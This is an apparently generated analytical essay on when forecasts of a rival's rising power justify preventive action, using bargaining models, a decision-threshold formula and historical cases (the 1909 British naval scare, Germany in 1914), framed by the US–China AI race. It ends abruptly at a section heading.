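# Acting early on forecasts of a rival's advantage: historical cases and the US–China AI race

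## What preventive action is and when a forecast could justify it

Preventive action is a step that a state takes now, at some sacrifice, to stop a rival gaining an advantage later. It may be a war, a single air strike, sabotage, an arms buildup, trade controls, or a decision to keep a discovery secret. Leaders accept the sacrifice because they forecast that the balance between the two countries will turn against them. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because a finished Trans-Siberian railway would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to keep two hostile states from getting nuclear weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the same reasoning to a state whose rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive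 tasks.

Political scientists often use the narrower term "preventive war". Levy, in *Preventive War*, reserves it for military force used to counter an adverse shift in military power, and treats arms buildups, covert action and new alliances as other strategies with the same aim. This distinction helps explain why wars start but is less useful for judging forecasts. Governments rely on predictions to justify both embargoing a rival and bombing one, although the consequences of a wrong prediction differ.

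Levy calls the shared reasoning "better now than later". Leaders who reason this way usually also believe in a closing window, meaning that acting is possible or easy now and will not be later.

### Prevention and pre-emption

Pre-emption means striking first because one believes an attack is about to happen. Levy distinguishes it from preventive war by what leaders want. Leaders who pre-empt would rather have no war but think they have no choice, while those who fight preventively want a war soon because they expect a worse one, or worse terms, if they wait. A leader considering pre-emption can photograph troops already massing at a border, but one considering preventive war has to infer how strong a rival will be in ten years.

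*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), which a University of Maryland scholar wrote for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, argues that academics who accuse politicians of blurring pre-emption and prevention also have trouble separating them, and that much of the distinction is moral preference. The argument has some merit. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon compared pre-emption to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peace between them is self-enforcing if striking first improves the odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that this is a small-scale case of shifting power, because a state that waits gives the other side the chance to strike first. Pre-emption and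 prevention therefore overlap in theory, but the forecast behind a pre-emptive strike covers days while the forecast behind a preventive one covers years, which is enough to distinguish them when judging how far to trust the forecast.

### Why a declining state might prefer war now

War is destructive, so there should be some division of what two states are disputing that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that states sometimes fail to agree on one partly because a rising state cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it is stronger. He calls this a commitment problem.

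The following example loosely follows Powell's version of the model. A rising state and a declining state both want a province that yields 100 a year for the next ten years. A war would give the winner the whole province but cut its yield by a fifth. If they fight this year, the declining state wins with probability 0.8. If they fight in any later year, that probability is 0.3.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 800 = 640 to the declining state and 0.2 × 800 = 160 to the rising one, for a total of 800. Peace is worth 1,000 in total, 200 more than war. A split of 70 a year for the declining state and 30 for the rising state would give them 700 and 300, so both would do better than by fighting.

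In the second year, the rising state could win a war with probability 0.7. A war over the nine remaining years would then be worth 0.7 × 720 = 504 to it, or 56 a year, so it would no longer accept 30 a year. The declining state can foresee this. The most it can get from peace is all 100 in the first year and 44 a year for the next nine, or 496 in total. War now is worth 640 to it, so it fights.

Nobody in this story has made a mistake. Both states know the odds, and both know that the war will waste 200. Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out when the power shift, a change in relative strength large enough to alter what each side could win by fighting, exceeds the surplus that peace preserves. Here the value of war to the rising state jumps by 344 (from 160 to 504) and the surplus is 200. Had the declining state's chance slipped only to 0.6, the jump would have been 128, and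 a peaceful bargain would have held. Fearon's own condition has the same shape. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and in the next period, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one.

Fearon pointed out that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. The Carnegie Council has published a familiar objection to preventive war, that its advocates assume a later war is inevitable when almost nobody can know this. The objection applies to many real advocates, but not to Fearon's declining state, which needs only to expect worse terms. Anyone who uses this reasoning must also accept that the stakes are modest, since the state stands to lose better terms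 (in the example, 44 a year where there might have been 70) and does not face national destruction.

Fearon also noted that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack on it. Levy could think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself.

Preventive conflict also seems more likely against weak opponents. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub reasoned that a state loses less by fighting a weak opponent, so a smaller shift in power is enough to make fighting worthwhile. Schub tested this on pairs of states that could anticipate a shift, mostly rivals with nuclear programmes. The estimated probability of preventive conflict was 16 per cent at the baseline. Moving from a fairly even pair, Egypt and Iraq, to a lopsided one, the United States and Iraq, added 21 percentage points. Schub concedes that anticipated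 shifts are not random across pairs of states, so the figure may partly reflect which weak states start nuclear programmes. Schub infers that bargaining between near-equals fails only when the shift is very large, which would be good news for the United States and China.

### When the arming is hidden

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war the power shift arrives like a season, and everyone knows its size and date. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to arm. That changes the problem, because a state can decide otherwise, and because it can hide what it decides. Their argument goes roughly like this:

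1. Suppose a weaker state is thinking about a weapons programme and its stronger rival can see everything it does. The rival would attack before the programme matured. The weaker state foresees this and does not start, so peace holds and the rival never has to carry out the threat.
2. Now suppose the rival cannot see. The weaker state might finish the weapon before anyone notices and present it as an accomplished fact. Arming becomes tempting.
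3. The rival knows about the temptation. If it waits for conclusive proof it may wait too long, so it may strike on inconclusive evidence.
4. Some of the states it strikes will not have been arming.

Debs and Monteiro also find, counterintuitively, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to target states that are not arming. They illustrate this with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The reason is easier to see with a rule for when a strike is worthwhile.

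### The action threshold

Weather forecasting has a simple rule for when to act on a forecast. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers someone who can pay C for protection against a storm that would otherwise cost them L. If they know only the storm's probability, they do best on average by protecting whenever that probability is above C/L and never when it is below.

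Preventive action needs one more term, because it rarely removes the whole danger. Let p be the probability of the forecast, L the loss if it comes true, e the share of that risk that acting removes, and C the full cost of acting. A government that does nothing expects to lose pL. A government that acts pays C for certain and still carries the part of the risk that remains, so it expects to lose C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is the better choice only if

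p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the forecast probability above which the expected benefit of acting exceeds its expected cost. With L = 100, e = 0.5 and C = 20, the threshold is 20/50, or 0.4. If the action also provokes a reaction, such as retaliation or the loss of an ally, that adds 10 to the cost, C becomes 30 and the threshold rises to 0.6. For a government that puts p at 0.5, the expected loss from doing nothing is 50. The expected loss from acting is 45 if the reaction is left out and 55 if it is included. Two ministers who agree about the rival could therefore disagree about whether to strike because only one of them has counted the reaction.

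The share e deserves as much suspicion as the probability. Levy notes that if a rival can rebuild within a few years, a strike may gain too little time to be worth its risk. In the example, with C back at 20, an e of 0.2 raises the threshold to 1, so even a certain forecast would not justify acting. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 lowers the original threshold of 0.4 to 0.04. Preventive arguments get most of their force from a large L, because if the loss would be permanent or total, a small probability is enough to justify acting. But L is also the number people are least likely to have evidence for, since it depends on a future that hasn't happened yet.

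A government gets few chances, so it may care much more about avoiding ruin than about minimising its average loss. Stephenson's results offer some support for accepting more false alarms in that case. In an example where the hazard strikes one day in thirty and protection costs a tenth of the loss, average losses are lowest when the forecaster raises a false alarm on 8 per cent of the safe days, while extreme losses are lowest at 23 per cent. But protection in that example has a fixed, known cost and always works, and neither is true of a war. A war can go catastrophically wrong, so a government trying to avoid the worst outcome has to consider the worst that could follow from going to war as well as from waiting.

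The threshold also explains the odd result about effective strikes. Suppose the stronger state cannot observe the weaker state's programme at all, and its strikes are damaging enough that a state sure of being hit would not arm. If weaker states armed more often than the threshold, the stronger state would always strike, and arming would no longer be worthwhile. If they armed less often, it would never strike, and they would gain a lot by arming. The frequency of arming therefore settles at the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, six in ten strikes hit a state that was not arming. If strikes cost less and work better, with C = 9 and e = 0.9, the threshold drops to 0.1, and nine in ten strikes hit a state that was not arming. Better strikes deter most of the states that would otherwise arm, so most of those that still look suspicious are not arming.

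### Probability and confidence

An analyst can estimate a probability of 0.5 after years of careful study or after none. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, therefore separate the probability of a claim from confidence in it, meaning how sound a basis the analyst has for the estimate. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ, and how far new information might move the estimate. In their survey experiment with national security professionals, each part separately affected the answers.

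The formula uses only p, so in classical decision theory the reliability of the evidence behind p doesn't matter. A probability of 0.5 calls for the same choice whether the evidence for it is weak or strong. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that reliability matters ethically, because many people think it wrong for a government to inflict harm without concrete grounds, much as a jury should not convict on a hunch, however strong.

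One example is the reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme. But analysts could find no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead, so Hayden could offer that judgment only with "low confidence". Bush decided against a strike on the grounds that his policy required an imminent threat. Israel bombed the site the same year. Imminence is the test for pre-emption, and few preventive strikes on an unfinished programme could pass it. Low confidence stopped an American attack in this case, but it is unclear whether Bush would have attacked on better evidence of a danger still years away.

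Even someone who cares only about averages should consider how far new information might move the estimate, because it affects whether to wait. In the earlier example, with L = 100, e = 0.5, C = 20 and p = 0.5, acting now has an expected loss of 45. If a year of further spying would move p to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, the government would act in the bad case, with an expected loss of 65, and do nothing in the good case, with an expected loss of 10. The average is 37.5, so waiting is better than acting now, even though p is already above the threshold. This result assumes that a strike in a year would have the same C and e as one today. People who believe the window is closing deny that assumption, and their belief is also a forecast that needs its own evidence.

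### Capability, intention and consequence

A forecast that a rival will soon be a danger combines several predictions. Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the strength of the preventive motive depends on, among other things, how fast leaders expect to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a later war is. Such expectations can be sorted into three kinds. A forecast of capability concerns what the rival will be able to do, and by when. A forecast of intention concerns what it will choose to do with that ability. A forecast of consequence concerns how much harm would follow and how long it would last.

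The p in the formula has to cover every step from the rival getting the weapon to its doing grave damage. If the rival has a 0.8 chance of getting the weapon, a 0.5 chance of using it for coercion once it has it, and a 0.5 chance of doing grave damage if it tries, the chance of grave damage is 0.2, half the threshold in the example. Newspapers are likely to report the 0.8, though, because counting factories and regiments is easier than judging intentions.

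Germany in 1875 illustrates the slide from one kind to another. France was recovering quickly from its defeat in 1871 and reorganising its army. In *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, Silverstone (2016) recounts that General Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, calculated that the reform would quickly add 144,000 soldiers. Moltke concluded that France would be ready for a war of revenge by 1877, and that this war would kill 100,000 more Germans than one fought soon. When the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, learned that France wanted to buy 10,000 saddle horses, he took it as a preparation for war. He banned the export of German horses to France but did not go to war. This makes sense in terms of the threshold, since the same fear was enough for an embargo but not for an invasion. Moltke's forecast of French strength may well have been sound, but France did not attack in 1877,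 and the two countries did not fight again until 1914.

### Forecasts that action spoils

Historians can say this about 1877 only because Germany held back. If Germany had attacked in 1875 and won, France would not have fought a war of revenge in 1877, and Moltke would have seemed right. A preventive action that works removes the evidence that could have shown it was unnecessary. If a government puts the chance of a rival's bomb at 0.7, strikes, and no bomb appears, nobody can tell from that outcome whether the forecast was good. This makes it hard to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Any evidence has to come from archives and inspectors afterwards, or from cases in which nobody acted on the forecast.

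Preventive action can also bring about the threat it was meant to stop. Silverstone's paradox is that a preventive war may succeed on the battlefield and still leave the attacker less secure, because the defeated state rearms for revenge and other states draw together against the aggressor. In 1875, talk of war alone began to draw other states together against Germany. After a Berlin newspaper raised the idea of an attack, Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, compared Bismarck to Napoleon and told his foreign secretary to explore an alliance with Russia. Bismarck had learned from this by November 1887, when Moltke and his deputy, General Waldersee, called for a winter attack on Russia, which they were sure was arming for immediate war. Bismarck agreed that the danger was growing but refused, arguing that even a victory would leave Germany with more enemies.

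In the formula, such a reaction counts either as a cost in C or as a smaller reduction in the risk in e, but not both. If a strike persuades a hesitant rival that it must have the weapon, e can turn negative, and then no probability is high enough to justify the strike. How often that happens is uncertain. Levy lists as an open question when strikes deter other challengers and when they prompt other states to arm.

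No formula can supply these numbers, so they have to come from history, and the same questions apply to each case. What exactly did the government forecast, and was it a capability, an intention or a consequence? What evidence was the forecast based on? Who dissented at the time, and did anyone listen? What did the rival then do? What were the downsides of acting, including any that came from the reaction to it?

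## The British naval scare of 1909

In March 1909 the British government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships by the spring of 1912, four more than its published plans implied. That year Britain committed to eight new ships, twice the number the government had initially been sure it wanted. Germany had about ten in the spring of 1912. Britain's preventive action was an arms buildup, and the intelligence behind it was better than the resulting forecast.

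### Why Britain counted dreadnoughts

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship whose main guns were all of the largest size. The idea was not new, as Navy General Board points out, but Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, publicised the ship so heavily that people came to call every similar ship a dreadnought. Counts of dreadnoughts usually included battle cruisers, which were faster and carried the same kind of gun. Older battleships now looked obsolete, and Britain had more of them than any other country.

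Britain usually judged its safety by the two-power standard, which required its fleet to outnumber the next two strongest fleets combined. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard as *Vote of Censure*, Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, said that Britain's army was too small to threaten Germany however strong the British navy became. But he warned that if Germany, with its large army, also had the stronger navy, Britain's existence would be at stake.

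For years Britain had also been able to build warships faster than any rival, so it could let another country start first and still finish ahead. While this lasted, Britain risked little by waiting for better evidence.

### What the Admiralty saw

In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010), the historian Seligmann reviews the reports that reached the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy. The early reports were about what Germany was able to build. In 1906 the naval attaché in Berlin, Philip Dumas, judged that six German yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years. Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched the arms firm Krupp, which was visibly enlarging its works at Essen. By July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships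 a year and complete them in two and a half to three years. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's own maximum at six a year.

None of this caused a panic, because nobody had evidence that Germany meant to use the capacity. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord (the minister in charge of the navy), later told the Commons that the Admiralty had known of Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907–8 (Hansard, 1909). Germany needed much of the expansion anyway to carry out its 1908 building law.

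On 13 October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships from the programme due to start in April 1909. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that the yards were collecting materials before the German parliament, the Reichstag, had voted any money. The Schichau yard in Danzig would not let Heath in, so in February 1909 the Admiralty turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now an executive at the arms firm Vickers. Schichau refused him too, and he walked out onto the ice in front of the yard to look. He saw workmen building the keel of a large battleship on a slip from which the yard had just launched a cruiser.

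These reports were right. At the end of March Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted in the Reichstag that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price, that the ships were still due 36 months after 1 April 1909, and that Schichau had begun early to avoid dismissing workers. The Admiralty had heard much the same explanation the previous August when, by his own later account, Dumas told Fisher that Germany was starting ships early to keep its yards busy in a slump. A letter Fisher sent McKenna ten days after that meeting gives the same reason.

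### From two early orders to 17 ships

To forecast 17 German ships from two early contracts, the Admiralty had to assume, among other things, that Germany had also placed early contracts for the other two ships of the 1909 programme, and that ships begun early would finish early. Slade saw no reason why Germany should not complete them in little more than two years. This did not sound absurd, since Britain had finished *Dreadnought* in 17 months by working overtime and ordering the gun mountings in advance.

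The last assumption was that Germany would keep hurrying. On the government's figures, the four early ships would bring Germany to 13 by the summer of 1911, so it would need four more to reach 17 by the following spring. Arthur Lee, who spoke for the Conservative opposition on the navy, said Germany would have to lay these down in the summer of 1909. If the three assumptions were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right was 34 per cent.

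The forecast submitted to the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, lost some of the hedging. Sir Alfred Winsloe, an admiral on the Admiralty's board, wrote privately in January 1909 that the board calculated Germany would have 17 ships by April 1912, and that 21 would be possible if Germany repeated the trick the next year. The list of conclusions submitted to Asquith, reproduced in Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, stated that Germany would "probably" have 21.

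McKenna gave Parliament the lower figure. The Spectator (1909) summarised his case as 17 German ships ready in April 1912, rather than the 13 implied by the published plans. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, put the figure for 1912 at 25, which Asquith called a physical impossibility, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Scare of 1909* (1912), a reprint of a hostile article from *The Economist*. A news report on Papers Past records that Tirpitz told the Reichstag Germany would have 13 in the autumn of 1912, and that he did not know where McKenna had got a larger number.

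| Who made the forecast | German dreadnoughts | Date it refers to | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British planners before the scare | 13 | Spring 1912 | Germany keeps to its published timetable |
| Admiralty, January 1909 | 17, possibly 21 | April 1912 | Early orders mean early ships; for 21, Germany does it again |
| McKenna in Parliament, March 1909 | 17 | April 1912 | Early orders mean early ships, and more follow |
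| Balfour, March 1909 | 25 | 1912 | German yards build far faster still |
| Tirpitz, March 1909 | 13 | Autumn 1912 | No acceleration |
| **Actual number** | **10** | **Spring 1912** | |

The actual number, ten German ships in spring 1912, comes from Seligmann. Arming All Sides gives nine for March 1912, and the difference probably depends on whether one counts a ship that was just finishing. Tirpitz was forecasting for a date some months later than the others, and his figure of 13 by autumn is compatible with ten in spring. The forecasts for earlier dates were less accurate. The Spectator (1909) reported Balfour's warning that Germany might have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten in December 1910, but Germany had five in February 1911.

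Neither of the two ships that Tirpitz had promised early entered service early. German yards in 1909 took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. The navy office kept changing designs and inspecting parts late, and the armour came from a combine with a near-monopoly, which set its own delivery schedule. Seligmann found little trace of either problem in the surviving intelligence papers, which are full of admiration for German workshops. Visitors to a shipyard can see cranes and lathes much more easily than a late delivery of armour. In March 1909 Germany did not yet have a dreadnought in commission, so the Admiralty could not measure how long one took to build and had to guess from the yards' equipment.

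### How four ships became eight

Asquith had made McKenna First Lord in 1908 partly because he expected him to resist the admirals' demands for money, but the reports from Germany changed McKenna's mind. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Winston Churchill led the opposition in cabinet, and Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". In January the admirals on the board signed a statement that the acceleration was real, and let it be known that they would resign if ministers ignored it.

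The cabinet compromised by publishing estimates in March 1909 that provided for four dreadnoughts and asked for power to order four more if necessary. A Conservative MP, George Wyndham, supplied the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". On 29 March his party moved a vote of censure, demanding all eight at once. Lee argued that German intentions could change within a week while a battleship took two years to build, so Britain should plan for what Germany could do. Balfour cited the Admiralty's mistakes as a reason to build more ships. If the Admiralty could not know what was happening in German yards, he said, relying on a small margin was madness.

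Grey replied that Germany had told him it would not have 13 ships until the end of 1912, and that he accepted this in good faith. But he added that a lack of information could be as good a reason to build as positive information, and that the government would give national safety the benefit of any doubt. Under this rule, the ships would be justified unless Britain had proof of German restraint. Few in the Admiralty would have accepted Tirpitz's word as proof, because he had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule and had now admitted doing it. Fisher wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying". Germany's forecast turned out to be the most accurate, although it was the least trusted at the time.

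The Commons rejected the censure motion by 353 votes to 135, and the government waited. Despite the slogan, this was sensible, because the government could gather four more months of information without delaying the ships. McKenna had told MPs, as recorded in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), that the Admiralty could wait until July to order the second four and still have them by March 1912. In the meantime, the Admiralty arranged for manufacturers to expand their plant for gun mountings, where Britain's capacity was most doubtful.

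It is less clear that the government used the information. In July McKenna announced that it would build the second four ships (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*). His new evidence was that Italy and Austria had each decided to build four dreadnoughts. He cited one ship laid down early as proof of German acceleration. The Italian and Austrian ships mattered under the two-power standard, but they were not what had frightened the country in March. The Commons approved the money by 290 votes to 98. In February 1911 the MP Robert Harcourt asked why the government had ordered the extra four when it had sought them only because Germany might have 17 ships, and Germany had since given the figure as 13 (Hansard, 1911). McKenna said the answer was too long for question time and promised to deal with it in a later debate.

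The estimates for 1909–10 came to about £35.1 million, an increase of £2.8 million. They contained no money for the second four ships, which were paid for in later years. The next estimates, in Hansard (1910), were £40.6 million. *The Economist* calculated that British naval estimates had risen by £12 million since the scare began and German ones by £3 million. The £12 million paid for later programmes as well as the four ships. The scare also did diplomatic harm, though this is harder to measure. When Churchill, by then First Lord, proposed a year's pause in shipbuilding in 1912, Tirpitz dismissed it as another dishonest British manoeuvre, "like the Mulliner scare".

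### Mulliner and the historians

H. H. Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made gun mountings and was short of orders. In May 1906 he warned the government that Krupp was expanding enormously. The Admiralty had known about the expansion since 1905, and when Mulliner's first letter arrived, Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, noted that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable. Mulliner kept up his warnings for three years and repeated them to ministers at 10 Downing Street on 3 March 1909. The admirals had signed their statement seven weeks before that meeting, but Arming All Sides, a site that campaigns against the arms trade, treats the meeting as decisive because the enlarged estimates appeared about ten days later. Mulliner owes his fame mostly to the letters he wrote to *The Times* from August 1909, complaining that the Admiralty had treated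 him badly.

He fit the older account of the scare, in which arms makers, newspapers and admirals panicked a peaceful government. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion". Paul Kennedy and Michael Balfour pointed out that Germany never accelerated its shipbuilding, and Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to get money.

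Seligmann argues that the intelligence was real, came from many sources and was correct about the early contracts. He also shows that the Admiralty believed it. McKenna risked his career for a policy he had spent years opposing. Winsloe gave the same numbers in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to mislead. The Admiralty still described the early contracts as fact in an internal paper of January 1913, long after the political controversy had subsided.

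This refutes the charge of invention, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that some sources had a financial interest. Dawson, whose reports did much to confirm the attaché's, worked for a firm that sold guns and warships to the navy. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he had been a naval officer. Tirpitz's admission later proved that Dawson was telling the truth on the main point, but the Admiralty could not have known that in February.

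Seligmann also concedes that the Admiralty put the worst possible interpretation on everything it heard, but he calls this prudence. Prudence is a fair defence of building ships to insure against the worst case. It is a weaker defence of telling the prime minister that 21 German dreadnoughts were probable, because "probable" should describe a best estimate.

### Whether the extra ships mattered in 1914

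The best defence of the decision is that Britain was at war with Germany five years later and was glad of every battleship. In a 2016 essay, Seligmann counts 32 dreadnought battleships that Britain had ordered by August 1914. Germany did not reach 21 dreadnoughts until after the war had begun. The figures are not quite comparable, since the British one includes unfinished ships and leaves out battle cruisers, but Britain would still have been ahead on paper with four fewer ships. The margin would have been smaller on any given day, with some ships in dock and others far from the North Sea, and four ships might then have mattered a good deal.

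If a British dreadnought took about two years to build, the Admiralty could have waited until the spring of 1912, rather than ordering in 1909, to order ships for 1914. By then it would have known that Germany had ten dreadnoughts. But British yards could start only a limited number of ships each year, and a cabinet that had refused to fund the four extra ships during the scare might never have funded them after it passed.

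A better argument for building the ships does not depend on what happened in 1914. Britain feared a nearly total loss, and guarding against it required four ships that would still be useful against another enemy if the forecast was wrong. Even a small chance of 17 German dreadnoughts was therefore enough to justify building them. Ministers could have said that they doubted the figure but wanted the ships as insurance. McKenna instead based the case on German shipyards, and in February 1911 he had to tell the Commons that the four German ships behind the scare were still not finished.

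## Germany in 1914 and in 1936: a war chosen and a war declined

Five years after the naval scare, Germany's leaders faced a more frightening forecast than Britain had. The General Staff, which planned the army's campaigns, expected that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong to defeat. Germany went to war in August 1914 and lost. In March 1936 Germany was the rising state, and Britain and France declined to fight it over the Rhineland. Advocates of early action usually cite 1936 and seldom mention 1914, although Germany's generals reasoned in 1914 much as these advocates do.

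### Why 1917 frightened the General Staff

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, left his successor a plan to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation and then turn east. The plan depended on Russia being slow to mobilise, as it was in 1905 after a revolution and a lost war with Japan. From about 1910 German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilise faster, according to *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. The General Staff then calculated that by 1917 Germany would have little chance of beating Russia.

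In June 1914 Russia adopted a "Great Programme" to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent to 1,885,000 men by 1917, with 8,358 quick-firing field guns, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*. Germany had 6,004 guns in 1914. Even France, Russia's ally, was unsure of the total, since its ambassador in St Petersburg reported a target of 1.7 million men that same month.

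France lent Russia money for railways because it wanted Russia to attack Germany quickly and draw German troops away from the west. In 1913 the two countries agreed on loans of 500 million francs a year, on condition that within four years Russia built the 5,330 kilometres of line the generals wanted. A French officer calculated that the programme would give Russia seven lines to one stretch of its western frontier, four of them continuing across the Vistula. In August 1913 the Russian chief of staff, General Zhilinsky, promised to have 800,000 men on the German border by the fifteenth day of mobilisation. On Schlieffen's timetable, most of the German army would remain in France for another three and a half weeks.

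The rise in Russian strength was partly a response to Germany, as the encyclopedia's figures suggest.

| | Germany | France | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime army, 1912 | 646,000 | 612,000 | 1,332,000 |
| Peacetime army, 1914 | 811,000 | 850,000 | 1,300,000 (1913) |
| Army spending, 1912 | £52.1 million | £43.4 million | £67.6 million |
| Army spending, 1913 | £78.3 million | £44.2 million | £75.8 million |

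Germany raised its army spending by half in a single year and overtook Russia. Comparing Russia's guns in 1917 with Germany's in 1914 also assumes that Germany would not strengthen its army in those three years. Germany could have expanded it further, because it did not call up all the men liable to serve. Helmuth von Moltke, Schlieffen's successor and the nephew of the general who feared France in 1875, asked for this expansion, which would have been a far cheaper preventive action than a war. But by May 1914 it was clear that the Reichstag would not fund it, because the left refused more taxes on consumption and the right was still furious about the new taxes on wealth.

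### What Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg said

Moltke's statements leave little doubt that he wanted war soon. In December 1912 he said of a future war "the sooner, the better", and he repeated the phrase in early June 1914. In May 1914 he told Conrad, his Austrian counterpart, that any further delay would reduce their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. A few weeks later he told Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Both conversations appear in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*. In July, after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, the Saxon military attaché reported Moltke as saying that Germany would never again find the situation so favourable.

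The army also had a low opinion of its enemies' existing forces. Lambi, in *Epilogue conclusions*, records its view that Russian troops lacked confidence and that French training and morale had suffered while France moved from two years of military service to three. Because the army thought its enemies were weak but would be strong in three years, it saw a closing window. Underestimating their current strength or overestimating their future strength would make the window look narrower than it was.

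A German chancellor had some reason to discount advice to start a preventive war. Bismarck had rejected such advice in 1875 and 1887, and Germany was not attacked. Schlieffen probably lost his job because he called for preventive war in 1905.

The views of Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, are less clear. *Die Gesandtenberichte 1914* (Dirr, 1925) includes a report of 4 June 1914 in which the Bavarian envoy found him "not at all optimistic" about the general situation. When they discussed preventive war, Bethmann Hollweg said that Germany's best chance had been in 1905, that the Kaiser had never fought such a war and never would, and that a world war might topple many thrones. In July, though, an aide heard him say that in a few years Germany would no longer be able to fend off Russia.

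*The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) quotes the liberal politician Conrad Haussmann's note of a conversation with Bethmann Hollweg in February 1918, seven months after Bethmann Hollweg lost office: "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." Bethmann Hollweg added that the soldiers had told him Germany could still fight without being defeated in 1914 but not two years later. By 1918 he had good reason to call the war defensive and to share the blame with the generals. His remark in July 1914 is stronger evidence because he made it before he knew how the war would go.

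### Russia at war

When war broke out, Russia had carried out hardly any of the programme, having formed one new army corps in Warsaw and one rifle brigade in Finland. Yet it invaded East Prussia in mid-August, weeks before Schlieffen's plan would have freed German troops from France, so the General Staff had been right to worry about speed. The invasion ended in disaster at Tannenberg, where the Germans destroyed one of the two Russian armies. But it frightened Moltke into sending east two corps that he then needed at the battle of the Marne, where the attack on France failed.

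Over the next three years Russia had plenty of men but used them poorly. It drafted more than 7 million in the first year, and its railways carried more freight and passengers per route than before the war, as 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) shows. By 1917 it had mobilised 15 or 16 million men and still had 202 infantry divisions, after about 2 million men had died and as many had been captured. The tsar abdicated in March 1917, and a year later the Bolsheviks signed a peace on German terms. The Russian state therefore collapsed in the year by which the General Staff had expected Russia to be unbeatable.

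The German General Staff's forecast about Russia in 1917 cannot be tested, because it assumed three more years of peace in which Russia could train officers, lay track and buy guns. Instead, the war used up Russia's men and money, and the revolution grew largely out of that strain. The revolution therefore does not show that the forecast was wrong.

Some indirect evidence counts against the forecast of Russian strength. French military attachés, who had far better access than the Germans, filled their reports with accounts of wasted training time, decrepit generals and corrupt administrators. Agitation had continued in some army and navy units after the revolution of 1905. Russia's finance minister disliked the railways the generals wanted and tried to replace them with lines that had some commercial use. A military programme of this size, run by such a government, would probably have finished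 late and delivered less than planned. Most foreign observers judged Russia by the number of its divisions and did not question whether the state could support them.

Even a complete programme would only have given Russia the ability to attack. In January 1914 the French ambassador remarked to Tsar Nicholas II that the road to Constantinople through Vienna was not a straight one, and the tsar replied that it went through Berlin. His reply was hostile, but it does not amount to a plan to attack Germany in 1917. If Germany feared only worse terms later, as in the commitment problem, it stood to lose influence in the Balkans and in European disputes generally. That loss would have been small compared with the damage of a world war.

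The argument for war also depended on a second forecast, that Germany could win in 1914, and unlike the first, this one was tested. Moltke himself doubted it. He expected a long war and wanted to build up stocks for it, but the war ministry blocked him. He left the Netherlands out of the invasion so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade, which makes sense only if he thought Britain might join the war. On 29 July he warned Bethmann Hollweg in a memorandum that the crisis threatened to unleash a world war (Moltke 1914, reprinted in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, German History in Documents). He expected war to do enormous damage and was unsure Germany would win, but he recommended it anyway because he was sure that waiting would be worse. The war caused nearly 40 million casualties, and the German monarchy did not survive it.

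### How far fear of Russia caused the war

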